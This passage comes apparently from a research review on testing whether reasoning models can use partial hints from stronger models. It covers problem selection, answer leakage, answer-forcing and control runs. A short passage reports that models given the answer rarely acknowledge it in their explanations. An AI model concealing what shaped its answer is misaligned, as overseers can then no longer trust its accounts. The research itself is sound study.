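An experiment that tests several models can give each model the problems it fails, or use only the problems that all of them fail. Li and Goyal did both, calling the two kinds of set individual and shared. The choice matters a great deal, since the 9.2% ceiling mentioned earlier applies to the shared set, while the best score on an individual set was 35.0%.

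A separate set for each model, containing the problems it fails alone, shows how often a hint helps that model succeed. These sets are a poor basis for comparing models, because stronger models fail fewer problems, and the ones they fail are harder. With QwQ-32B as the guide, Li and Goyal had 363 problems for R1-Qwen-1.5B, the weakest of the ten models, and 162 for R1-Qwen-32B, the strongest. If the stronger model scores lower, it may use hints badly, or its set may just lack the easier problems.

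A shared set puts every model on the same problems and contains fewer borderline cases, because each problem must pass the filter once for each model. If ten models each solve a problem on 10% of attempts, it passes all ten filters only about 13% of the time, compared with 81% for one filter. However, the strongest model largely determines what remains, so the set leaves out problems that are slightly too hard for the weaker models, where a short hint might help them most.

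Very strong models fail too few problems for either method to work. Li and Goyal dropped their five strongest models from this test because they solved nearly every problem. Testing today's leading models requires much harder problems, but the guide still needs a correct solution to each one. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such problems with verified, readable solutions to become harder to find.

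### Wrong answer keys, unsuitable guides and remembered solutions

Problems with wrong official answers tend to end up among a model's failures. Suppose 15 of 1,500 official answers (1%) are wrong. If a good model fails 150 problems, including those 15, they make up a tenth of its failures. Hints cannot help on these problems, since a model that reaches the right answer is marked wrong. The share of such problems grows as models improve, and limiting the set to problems that several models all fail raises it further.

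Errors in grading have a similar effect. Li and Goyal checked answers with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, then had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, recheck every answer the program had rejected. This can recover correct answers that were rejected for their unusual format, but it can't detect errors in the answer key.

A better safeguard is to require that the guide reach the official answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. They kept a question only if a strong model could produce a solution that a grader accepted. They also excluded other questions, such as those with images or multiple-choice answers, which left 176. The requirement removes most questions whose official answer is wrong, though a guide may reproduce a wrong answer it has memorised or make the same mistake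 as whoever wrote the official answer. When several strong models agree on a different answer, a person should check the official one.

The guide must solve each problem, because otherwise it has no correct reasoning to pass on. The results therefore apply only to problems that the tested model fails and the guide can solve. Different guides may also solve different problems. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, Li and Goyal used 168 problems with DeepSeek-R1 as the guide, 213 with Qwen3-235B and 363 with QwQ-32B. To find out which guide gives the most useful hints, a researcher would have to compare them on problems they all solved.

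Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, is harder to detect. A model might fail a published problem alone, then see the first lines of a familiar solution and recall the rest, which would look like reasoning from a partial hint. Using problems published after the model's training data ends avoids most of this. Xu and colleagues call MATH-500, a sample of competition problems that Li and Goyal also used, "thoroughly contaminated". They report results for AIME 2026 separately where they can, because their model's training data ends in March 2025.

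### When pass@1 and pass@k disagree

Whether a model "cannot solve" a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. Imagine two models and 100 problems. Model A always solves three of them and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@50 are both 3%. Model B solves every problem on 1% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@50 is about 39%. A filter that keeps only problems a model fails on all eight attempts would keep 97 problems for A and about 92 for B. A hint would have to help A solve problems it never solves alone, but would only have to make B's occasional successes more frequent.

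Van Adrichem and colleagues found such a disagreement when they ranked seven weak models by average accuracy and by pass@k on a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' average accuracies were between 1.7% and 3.0%. At k = 5 the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation equivalent to putting 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. At k = 50 the correlation was almost zero, equivalent to 11 of the 21 pairs. On AIME, however, with a partly different group of seven weak models, the two measures gave the same order up to k = 50. A researcher who plans to say that one model has more problems out of reach than another should therefore fix k in advance and also report pass@1.

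### A selection procedure

1. Before running anything, fix the token limit, the temperature and the highest unaided solve rate that will count as failing alone. Ruling out a true rate of 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299.
2. Collect problems published after the tested model's training data ends. Have the guide solve each one, keep those where its answer matches the key, and check its reasoning for errors.
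3. Run the tested model eight times on each problem and discard any problem it solves. Run it 120 more times on the rest, again discarding any it solves. If 150 of 1,000 problems survive the first round, this takes 26,000 attempts at most, where running all 1,000 problems 128 times would take 128,000.
4. Look at how the failed attempts ended. If many of them hit the token limit, raise it and repeat the screening for those problems, then use the higher limit for every later run.
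5. Freeze the list. Run equal numbers of new attempts with and without the hint, in mixed order and on the same software, and keep every problem whatever the new baseline turns out to be.
6. Report the number of problems, both average solve rates, and the average difference with a confidence interval calculated across problems. If the test includes several models, give these figures for each model's own failures and for the problems they all fail.

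## Why the model's own earlier reasoning is left out

In Li and Goyal's guidability test, the guide's text comes before the tested model has written anything. They do not insert the hint into one of the model's earlier failed attempts, because the reasoning there may already contain errors that keep the model on a wrong path. If the model then failed, nobody could tell whether it was unable to use the guide's steps or unable to abandon its own.

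Suppose that on the base problem a model translates the numerals correctly but makes a subtraction error and writes 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 54. The divisors of 54 that are at least 17 are 18, 27 and 54, so the model answers 78 instead of 70. A hint that only translates the numerals agrees with what the model has already written, so it gives the model no reason to recheck the subtraction. If the model fails again, we learn almost nothing about its ability to use hints.

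Earlier reasoning can also make a useless hint seem helpful. Suppose half of a model's openings on a problem lead to the right answer 20% of the time and the other half never do, so its unaided solve rate is 10%. A researcher who inserts a hint with no useful information after one of the better openings will measure 20% and may conclude that the hint doubled the solve rate. When some of the model's own earlier steps are correct, researchers can't credit a success to the hint alone.

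### The recoverability test

Li and Goyal's recoverability test works as follows:

1. Take a problem the model solves alone, together with one of its correct traces.
2. Cut the trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, at the end of a sentence.
3. Add a short transition ("Wait. Let me think") and then the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different problem.
4. Let the model continue, and count how often it still answers the original problem correctly.

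The main mathematics results use 200 problems that each of the 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, so almost any failure is due to the interruption. On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding, where Li and Goyal tested 14 models.

Recovery had little to do with ability. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on the ordinary mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, about a twentieth of its size, scored 59.9% but recovered 98.4% of the time. Training seems to explain part of the difference. Small models trained on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than similar models trained on traces from two other teachers, even though their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points.

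Models recovered least often when the distraction came at the very start. Average recovery across the 15 models was 56% there, 77% a fifth of the way in and 81% at the four-fifths mark. R1-Qwen-32B went from 21.0% at the start to 70.5% at the one-fifth mark. Li and Goyal suspected that the opening restatement of the question anchors the reasoning that follows, even though it adds no information, so they repeated the test but kept the model's own first paragraph. Average recovery from a distraction at the start rose from 56% to about 85%. Several models also improved at the one-fifth mark, where the trace should already have contained that paragraph, so the rerun may have differed in some other way too.

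The guidability test removes this same opening, but the loss is probably smaller because the guide's trace usually begins by restating the same question. Li and Goyal checked that models whose thinking begins with a guide's text still solve at least 98% of the problems they always solve alone. That rules out a serious disruption, but a small handicap could go unnoticed on problems that easy. The risk is greater with a hint that starts in the middle of a solution and restates nothing. A researcher can guard against this by letting the tested model restate the question itself, checking that the restatement doesn't begin to solve the problem, and placing the hint after it. The unaided attempts should then start from the same restatement.

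The recoverability data also show how much a model's own correct steps can contribute. On problems that a model had solved only once in eight attempts, it still reached the right answer about 32% of the time after the interruption, averaged over the 15 models. The inserted text was irrelevant, but most of the interrupted traces still contained part of a correct solution. Had the insertion been a hint, it might have received the credit for raising the solve rate from about 12% to 32%. (The 12% is a rough estimate, and each model had only 200 problems spread over all solve rates.)

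### Do early mistakes hold a model back?

Li and Goyal's distractions come from unrelated problems, so their results don't show that a model's own errors on a problem hurt its performance on that problem. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests this more directly. For each model, the researchers picked ten AIME 2024 problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They kept the first 15% of one wrong response to each problem and had the model continue from there 16 times. Every model's accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when it started from scratch. Ten problems is a small sample, and some of the openings may have contained an unpromising approach rather than an error, but either would spoil a test of hints.

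*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a model that assumed early in a geometry problem that certain points lay on a single circle. It reached the right answer only after the researchers cut off the trace before the mistake and had the model derive the configuration again. When models got trapped like this, they tended to defend the early commitment in their later reasoning.

Being able to recognize unhelpful reasoning does not reliably stop a model from following it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked directly, the larger models could tell almost perfectly that a reasoning trace addressed a different question. But when the researchers inserted such a trace into the models' own thinking, the models often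 continued it. The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model after short insertions of this kind. In 28, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check steps within the wrong problem.

The same researchers also inserted complete wrong solutions to the right problem, written by a weaker model. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy considerably, but to at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch. This test is harsher than interrupting a model midway because the inserted trace already ends in a wrong answer.

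Wrong reasoning does harm in the question as well. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models a wrong draft solution and told them to verify it before solving the problem themselves. The problems were ones that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On 13 such problems from AIME 2025, one wrong draft had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
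|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |

In further tests on open models, accuracy usually still dropped when the models were told outright that the draft was wrong. The researchers also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because it let them compare the structure of solutions exactly. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions they wrote without it.

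Cheng, Zhu and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft before the training. But the trained model also made worse use of correct drafts, so a model that is better at ignoring its own mistakes may be worse at using a hint.

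The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that stronger models are less affected. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also concludes that overall capability is the main factor in robustness, and reports that a strong model recovered almost fully when it took over a weak model's trace. Li and Goyal found almost the opposite, perhaps because they tested a different kind of interruption. A capable model can check a flawed step in the right problem, but to return from an unrelated problem, it has to notice that it has left the original one.

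Models also sometimes recover from an early mistake without outside intervention, though often they don't. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined ordinary traces in which a reasoning step had failed. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 23.0% of these cases, two to three times as often as models without extended reasoning.

### What happens when the earlier reasoning is removed

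If a model's earlier errors prevent a solution, removing them should help. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this with two recent models on rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of characters. They stopped each model at points where its current answer was wrong and it had detected a conflict with the evidence. The model then continued with either its earlier reasoning in view or only the puzzle and a standardised note of the evidence and the conflict.

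| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models abandoned their wrong answers far more often, but they seldom found the right ones. The gains in the last column are five puzzles for one model and two for the other. So on most of these puzzles, anchoring was an obstacle, but not the only one. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors where the model's earlier answer had been correct, as expected if correct earlier steps help.

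Results from programming are mixed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small models shown their own failed program often wrote a nearly identical one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did 6.1 percentage points worse when asked to reflect on the failure before retrying than when it retried without seeing the old program. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model that had failed with quick attempts switched to slower reasoning. It solved 222 and 219 exercises in two runs that started a new conversation and 215 to 217 in three runs that kept the failed attempts, so removing those attempts helped modestly at most.

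*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gives some evidence for keeping the earlier reasoning. On real software bugs, retries that kept the record of the failed attempt succeeded 10.6 percentage points more often than plain retries, but the margin of error was about 19 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The record more clearly increased the agent's likelihood of editing the code at all.

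### Feedback with the failed attempts in view

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models very good feedback but kept all their previous answers and feedback in the prompt. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

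With the feedback, Llama-4-Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems after ten rounds, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Both conditions allowed the same number of retries, so the difference comes from the content of the feedback. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy the researchers estimated for a model that used all the feedback. Another model classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made at the end on four of the benchmarks, and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, to a failure to take up clear and accurate feedback.

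On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options, possibly because the failed attempts in the prompt anchored them. The main experiments always included those attempts, so they can't separate anchoring from an inability to carry out the advice. Jiang and colleagues improved results by sampling 25 answers and discarding any the model had already given. This fits with anchoring, but excluding answers known to be wrong would raise accuracy anyway.

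### When help arrives midway

One objection to the clean test is that real help usually comes after work has begun. A tutor looks at what the student has written, and an overseer steps in because the reasoning is going wrong. In *MentorCollab* (2026), a stronger model adds short passages while a smaller one generates its answer, sometimes correcting an error the smaller model has already made. Placing the guide's text first shows whether a model can build on correct reasoning, but not whether it can abandon a wrong approach it has already started.

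Models can benefit from help that arrives midway through an attempt. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* proposes a method in which parallel attempts by the same model periodically exchange short summaries. A bad opening lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with this method, compared with 19.9 points without it. The timing of the exchange also seemed to matter. With a single exchange after about 4,000 tokens, the model solved 69.5% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 65.3% when the exchange came at the latest point tested and 64.5% with no exchange. Part of the decline with later exchange is probably because a late message cannot help an attempt that has already finished.

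Models may reject inserted text whatever its content. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that in early runs, a model would either stop reasoning immediately after a hint or start the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But" and return to its own approach. After the hints were rewritten in the model's style and both reactions were blocked for the next 200 tokens, the model took up hints more often, but on some problems it still ignored every one.

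A test with four cells can separate these effects. The researcher either keeps or removes the model's earlier reasoning and, in each case, either gives the hint or withholds it. The solve rates below are invented:

| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning removed | 5% | 40% |
| Own reasoning kept | 4% | 10% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- **40% against 5%:** how much the hint adds when the model starts clean. This is what the guidability test is meant to measure, provided it includes a fresh unaided baseline.
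- **4% against 5%:** how much the model's earlier reasoning helps or hurts by itself.
- **10% against 4%:** how much the hint adds when it arrives midway.
- **10% against 40%:** whether an overseer should insert the hint or restart the model with it.

In this example, the hint adds 35 percentage points when the model starts clean but only 6 when the hint comes midway, so the earlier reasoning prevents the model from using a hint it otherwise could. If the hint added little in both rows, the model's earlier reasoning would not be the main problem.

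The result depends on how the researcher chooses the earlier reasoning. Continuing from a random opening of one of the model's own attempts is the same as making an ordinary unaided attempt, so the two cells without a hint would have equal solve rates on average. To imitate an overseer who steps in when things go wrong, the researcher should take openings from failed attempts and cut them before the wrong answer appears. Both cells that keep the reasoning need the same openings, with new continuations from each. A grader should mark which openings already contain the idea in the hint, since those cases are weak evidence of what the hint added. The token limit has to leave enough room after the longest opening, or the kept reasoning will look harmful merely because it uses up space.

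A test that interrupts the model to give a hint needs a control for the interruption itself. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of sliding-tile puzzles, had models resume from the furthest valid position of a failed attempt, once with feedback and once without. Comparing the two shows what feedback adds beyond another try. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) also includes a condition with a neutral message after the failed move. Replacing the hint with a similar message would show whether any interruption makes the model reconsider.

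None of these studies fills all four cells with a correct partial solution. Guo and colleagues came close. They compared keeping the model's earlier reasoning with removing it. In a separate experiment, they added facts about the picture to the question, which raised the accuracy of three models by 10 to 16 percentage points. But the models in that experiment started from scratch, so it remains unknown whether the facts would have helped as much after a wrong start.

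## Telling the use of a hint from copying its answer

Starting the tested model without any earlier reasoning keeps its earlier mistakes out of the test, but the guide's text may still reveal the final answer. Even a trace cut off at half its length may already contain the solution.

### How an unfinished trace can contain the answer

On the base problem, a guide might reach the answer, 70, halfway through its trace and spend the other half checking it. It could work out that the two numerals equal 28 and 196 in base 21, and 56 and 448 in base 49, and that the first number divides the second in both cases. A hint made from the first 60% of this trace would contain the answer.

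In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much checking of this kind reasoning models do. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in traces by eight models on five sets of math problems. Depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens came after the first candidate. Over 90% of the time, the next candidate confirmed the one before it, and this extra reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The first candidate came later on AIME than on the easier MATH-500, so a prefix of a given length should reveal the answer less often on hard problems.

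How early the leaks begin depends on what counts as stating the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) searched about 50,000 correct MATH traces by 12 models for the first place where the text gave the right answer as a result, such as after "therefore" or "the answer is". The median position was 87% of the way through, but 15.6% of the traces gave the answer in the first half. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first mention of the answer, which came in the first fifth of the thinking in 38.7% of Qwen3-8B's outputs on MATH-500. Part of the gap between the two results is probably coincidence, since many MATH answers are small numbers that also turn up in the working.

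### Searching the hint

The simplest defence against copying is to search each hint for the answer and discard or shorten any hint that contains it. This is easy on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but the search may flag a number that appears for some other reason or miss an answer written in a different form, such as "21 + 49" instead of "70".

A language model can catch some of these other forms. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses one to check short conceptual hints. The checker sees the correct answer and must flag any mathematically equivalent value or expression, but it is told not to solve the problem. It should therefore flag "21 + 49" but not "b is 21 or 49", even though only adding the two numbers remains.

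Detectors also make mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments on small samples of sentences. On MATH, they used fixed search rules. 92% of the sentences these rules flagged stated the answer, but the rules missed 26% of the sentences that stated it. For multiple-choice questions in science and law-school admissions tests, they used a language model, and about a third of the sentences it flagged did not commit to an answer.

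Even a perfect search would find only answers stated explicitly in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that models often settle on an answer internally and keep writing before they state it. A guide's text might therefore suggest the answer for some time before naming it.

### Forcing an immediate answer

Answer-forcing measures how much a hint reveals about the answer, even when the hint doesn't state it. The researcher cuts a reasoning trace short, gives the tested model this prefix as a hint, marks the reasoning as finished and makes the model answer at once. In a second run, the model gets the same prefix but may continue reasoning. If it succeeds only in the second run, the prefix alone did not give it the answer.

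A correct forced answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have copied the answer, done a short calculation without writing it down, or been able to answer without the prefix. A forced run with no prefix shows how often the model can answer without help.

Cheng and colleagues built *Reasoning that Travels* around this comparison. They paired each of three guides (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B) with each of four weaker tested models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and SmolLM3-3B). Each guide wrote one trace per problem, and the tested models received prefixes that grew by a tenth of the trace at a time. At each length, the tested models made five attempts with forced answers and five with continued reasoning, and the most common answer in each set counted.

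The problems came from three sources. AIME 2024 to 2026 has problems that require long derivations and end in one whole number. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and many of the questions depend on knowledge. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles whose clues determine who lives in which house and what else belongs there, so each answer is a grid with many cells.

With complete traces, the tested models nearly matched the guides' accuracy, with average gaps of 0.2 percentage points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. But a complete trace normally contains the answer, so shorter prefixes are more informative. The researchers looked for the first prefix at which each tested model became correct and checked whether the full answer had appeared by then. They counted only cases where the guide was right and the tested model succeeded at least once.

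| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides' accuracy | 70.0–84.4% | 75.6–83.2% | 79.6–96.0% |
| Tested models' unaided accuracy | 15.6–45.6% | 40.7–63.4% | 8.1–61.9% |
| First successes before the full answer appeared, forced answers | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First successes before the full answer appeared, continued reasoning | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the point where the guide stated the answer when models were forced to answer, but 88.1% came before that point when they could continue reasoning. So the models usually could not get the answer directly from an early prefix, but could reach it by reasoning further.

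The forced AIME results have another sign of copying. The accuracy curves of the four tested models almost coincided, although their unaided accuracies ranged from 15.6% to 45.6%. Van Adrichem and colleagues explain why giving away answers has this effect. If a test supplies the correct answer with probability H and otherwise leaves the model to work alone, then

accuracy = H + (1 − H) × unaided accuracy.

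Every model with an unaided accuracy of zero gets the same curve, however close it was to solving the problems. A partial solution should distinguish these models, because some can make better use of it than others.

Results on MMLU-Pro are harder to interpret because the tested models knew or guessed different amounts, so their accuracy already differed when they were forced to answer with no prefix. An early success may have had little to do with the guide, so Cheng and colleagues did not try to explain the successes with continued reasoning in the same way.

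A ZebraLogic trace fills in the answer grid cell by cell, so checking only for the full answer misses most of the leakage. When models were forced to answer right after the prefix, the prefix at which they first succeeded already stated 82.8% of the correct cells on average. When they could continue reasoning, the average was 37.7%. Forced answers therefore depended on a mostly complete grid, while models that could continue often worked out most of it themselves. When an answer has several parts, researchers should record the share that the hint reveals.

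### What the AIME result leaves open

Cheng and colleagues did not limit the main comparison to problems that the tested models fail alone. A model that can solve a problem without help will probably also succeed with the shortest prefix, and this counts as a success before leakage even if the prefix did not help.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The guides solved 77% of the AIME problems on average, and the tested models solved 34% alone. Problems that the tested models could already solve may therefore make up as much as 45% of the cases counted. If the models solved all of these before the answer leaked, removing them would lower the share of successes that came before leakage from 88.1% to about 78%.

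Lucky retries are a more serious problem. A model gets a new set of attempts at every prefix length, and the analysis records its first success. Suppose the model solves a problem on 30% of attempts and needs three correct answers out of five to pass. Without a hint, it fails 84% of the time. If the guide states the answer in its seventh part, the model gets six more sets of five attempts before the answer is revealed, and it will pass on at least one of them 66% of the time even if the prefixes don't help.

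The researchers examined 494 prefixes with which the tested model, having failed without a prefix, succeeded before the answer leaked. A language model sorted the prefixes by the kind of help they contained, and people agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. In 235 prefixes, the help was mainly an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. Another 234 contained actual progress, such as an intermediate result, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear.

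The base problem is one of the unclear cases. GPT-OSS-20B's prefix contained little more than a statement that the numerals had to be interpreted in base b and a discussion of which digits were allowed. The tested model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, failed without a prefix but succeeded with this one. Luck is a plausible explanation, since the prefix didn't contain even the full first step of the solution.

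The search for leaked answers on AIME adds some uncertainty because it matched the correct number wherever it stood alone in the trace. A coincidental match would date the leak too early, making the forced successes look more like copying and hiding some genuine successes with continued reasoning. The search would miss an answer written as an unfinished sum, which would have the opposite effect.

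The study therefore gives good evidence that models can use a partial trace to reach an answer the trace does not state. It does not show how much the trace raised their chances of solving problems they almost never solve alone. Measuring that would require average solve rates at each prefix length and a fresh unaided baseline on those problems.

### Rewriting the solution without its answer

Researchers can also remove the answer from a hint before the test begins. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for AIME problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They first had strong models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME and GPT-5.5 on the other questions, attempt each problem until there were ten correct solutions. They then gave a model the problem, a solution and the answer, and told it to rewrite the solution so that it stopped before the final step and never stated the answer.

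To audit the result, the researchers searched every rewritten solution for the answer string. It appeared in 19 of the 600 AIME solutions, but only 4 of those stated it as the answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, it appeared in 158 of 1,760 solutions, 2 of which stated it as the answer. Most of the other matches were harmless, such as a quantity given in the problem or part of a longer number, but some were the value just before the final step, which may leave the model very little to do.

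The audit shows that the rewriting nearly always removed the literal answer. It could not detect equivalent expressions, and it did not measure how much work was left. A solution to the base problem that ends with "b must be 21 or 49" would pass the search, though a model would only have to add the two numbers to finish it. Answer-forcing is useful here too, because high forced accuracy would show that the remaining step is trivial.

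A guide that cannot solve a problem can be shown the answer and asked for a solution that reaches it, but it is then more likely to state the answer early. Lee and colleagues tested this on 935 mathematics problems. The guide stated the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 47.4% of the time when it had seen the answer, compared with 26.6% when it had not. Telling it to derive the result before stating it lowered the higher rate only to 36.0%.

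These solutions were also worse for training. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained on solutions written without seeing the answer, although every solution in both sets was correct. The experiment tested training, not hints, but it suggests that a solution written backwards from its answer may leave out the search that a tested model needs to see. Having the guide solve the problem first and removing the answer afterwards avoids this.

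Rewriting a solution changes what the test measures. The rewritten version is shorter and tidier than a raw trace, so it can't show whether a model can continue another model's actual thinking. To test that, it is better to cut the raw trace before the answer first appears.

### Models do not always use an answer they are given

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unspoken Hints* that giving a model the correct answer does not guarantee that it will answer correctly. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on 100 AIME problems and, in some runs, added the correct answer straight after the problem. One version attributed the answer to a professor, and another presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete.

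| Help given | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Answer, attributed to a professor | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| Answer, presented as restricted data | 70.8% | 92.5% |
| Answer as a sum with two operations, attributed to a professor | 25.5% | 75.3% |

Even when given the answer, GPT-4o got 29% to 52% of the problems wrong, depending on the wording. When the answer was given as an expression that only had to be evaluated, GPT-4o did little better than without help. These are older models with a limit of 3,000 tokens, and the percentages exclude responses in the wrong format, which made up 27% to 47% of Gemini's responses in these runs. Current models may well accept a correct answer more readily. Still, the results show that a model that fails with a hint doesn't necessarily lack the ability to use it. The model may have disregarded the hint, and changing the wording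 can affect how often that happens.

The models rarely mentioned the answer they had received. In the two runs where GPT-4o saw the plain answer, it mentioned that answer in only 3% to 4% of responses. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it copied.

A better way to tell the two apart is to change the answer in the hint. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions to grade-school problems, but with a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. A model that repeats the wrong answer after correct steps is copying, while one that gives the right answer must have used the steps or solved the problem by itself.

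Garcia's small models relied on stated answers far more than GPT-4o did, perhaps because they saw the answer at the end of a worked solution, while GPT-4o saw it in a remark after the problem. Copying may therefore depend on the format of the hint as well as on the model.

### Comparison runs for a fair test

Checking for leakage rules out only one alternative explanation. A fair test needs several comparison runs.

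| Comparison run | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts without a hint | Successes that the model would have had anyway |
| An irrelevant hint of equal length | Effects of adding any text in that position |
| The same hint with a forced answer | Success by reading the answer off the hint |
| The given answer alone | Failure because the model disregards what it is given |
| Equal and larger token limits | A gain that comes only from having less left to write |
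| Hints from several guides | A result peculiar to one guide's style or habits |
| The same hint in the question and in the thinking | A result peculiar to one position |

The irrelevant hint works like a placebo in a drug trial, but it has to be chosen carefully because text from another problem can seriously mislead a model, as Li and Goyal found in their recoverability test. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time alone, 4% after such text and 10% after the real hint. The real hint beats the placebo by 6 points even though it hasn't improved on the unaided rate. A safer placebo is text about the same problem that makes no progress on it, such as a long restatement of the question. Comparing the solve rate after the placebo with the unaided rate shows whether the placebo is neutral.

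Even when the hint counts towards the token limit, a hinted model may need to write less to finish than an unaided one. This is especially a concern when the limit is very tight, such as the 1,024 tokens that Roytburg and colleagues allowed for continuing a trace. Repeating both conditions with twice the limit would help to check for this, because a gain that came only from saved space should shrink.

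Roytburg and colleagues also show why researchers should test more than one guide. They ranked 12 guides by how accurate two small models were after reading prefixes of the guides' traces, averaged over all prefix lengths. On MATH, Kimi-K2-Thinking came first. When the researchers gave no credit for prefixes that contained the answer, it fell to sixth and OpenReasoning-32B moved from second to first. Most of the other guides hardly changed places. Researchers who used only Kimi-K2-Thinking could have mistaken leaked answers for unusually helpful reasoning. Li and Goyal acknowledge some leakage in their prefixes, but they did compare several guides.

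Placing a hint in a model's thinking may make the model either more or less likely to follow it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into the thinking of two Qwen models reduced how often they included an item from over 99% of responses to less than 15%. But as the previous section described, models sometimes dismiss a hint in their thinking and return to their own approach.

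Each position also needs its own unaided baseline. When Roytburg and colleagues placed prefixes in Qwen3-4B's thinking, its average accuracy was 83% to 98%, depending on the guide. When they placed the prefixes in its visible response, the range was 78% to 97%. But the model's unaided accuracy was about 17 points higher when it could use its thinking, so the prefixes raised accuracy more in the visible response, perhaps because there was more room to improve.

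Moving a hint from the question to the model's thinking usually also removes the instruction to build on it. To separate the effects of these two changes, a researcher can add a sentence to the question telling the model that its thinking will begin with a correct partial solution. If the model then does equally well with the hint in either place, the instruction mattered more than the hint's position.

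## Tests that begin the model's thinking with a stronger model's reasoning

The main evidence that models make poor use of partial hints comes from one experiment, Li and Goyal's guidability test. Scores on the test were very low, and Li and Goyal drew a strong conclusion from them. Their published tables are detailed enough to check how much of that conclusion holds.

### The guidability experiment

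Li and Goyal used traces from three guides, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and put the opening part at the start of the tested model's thinking, as if the model had written it. The model then continued until it gave an answer.

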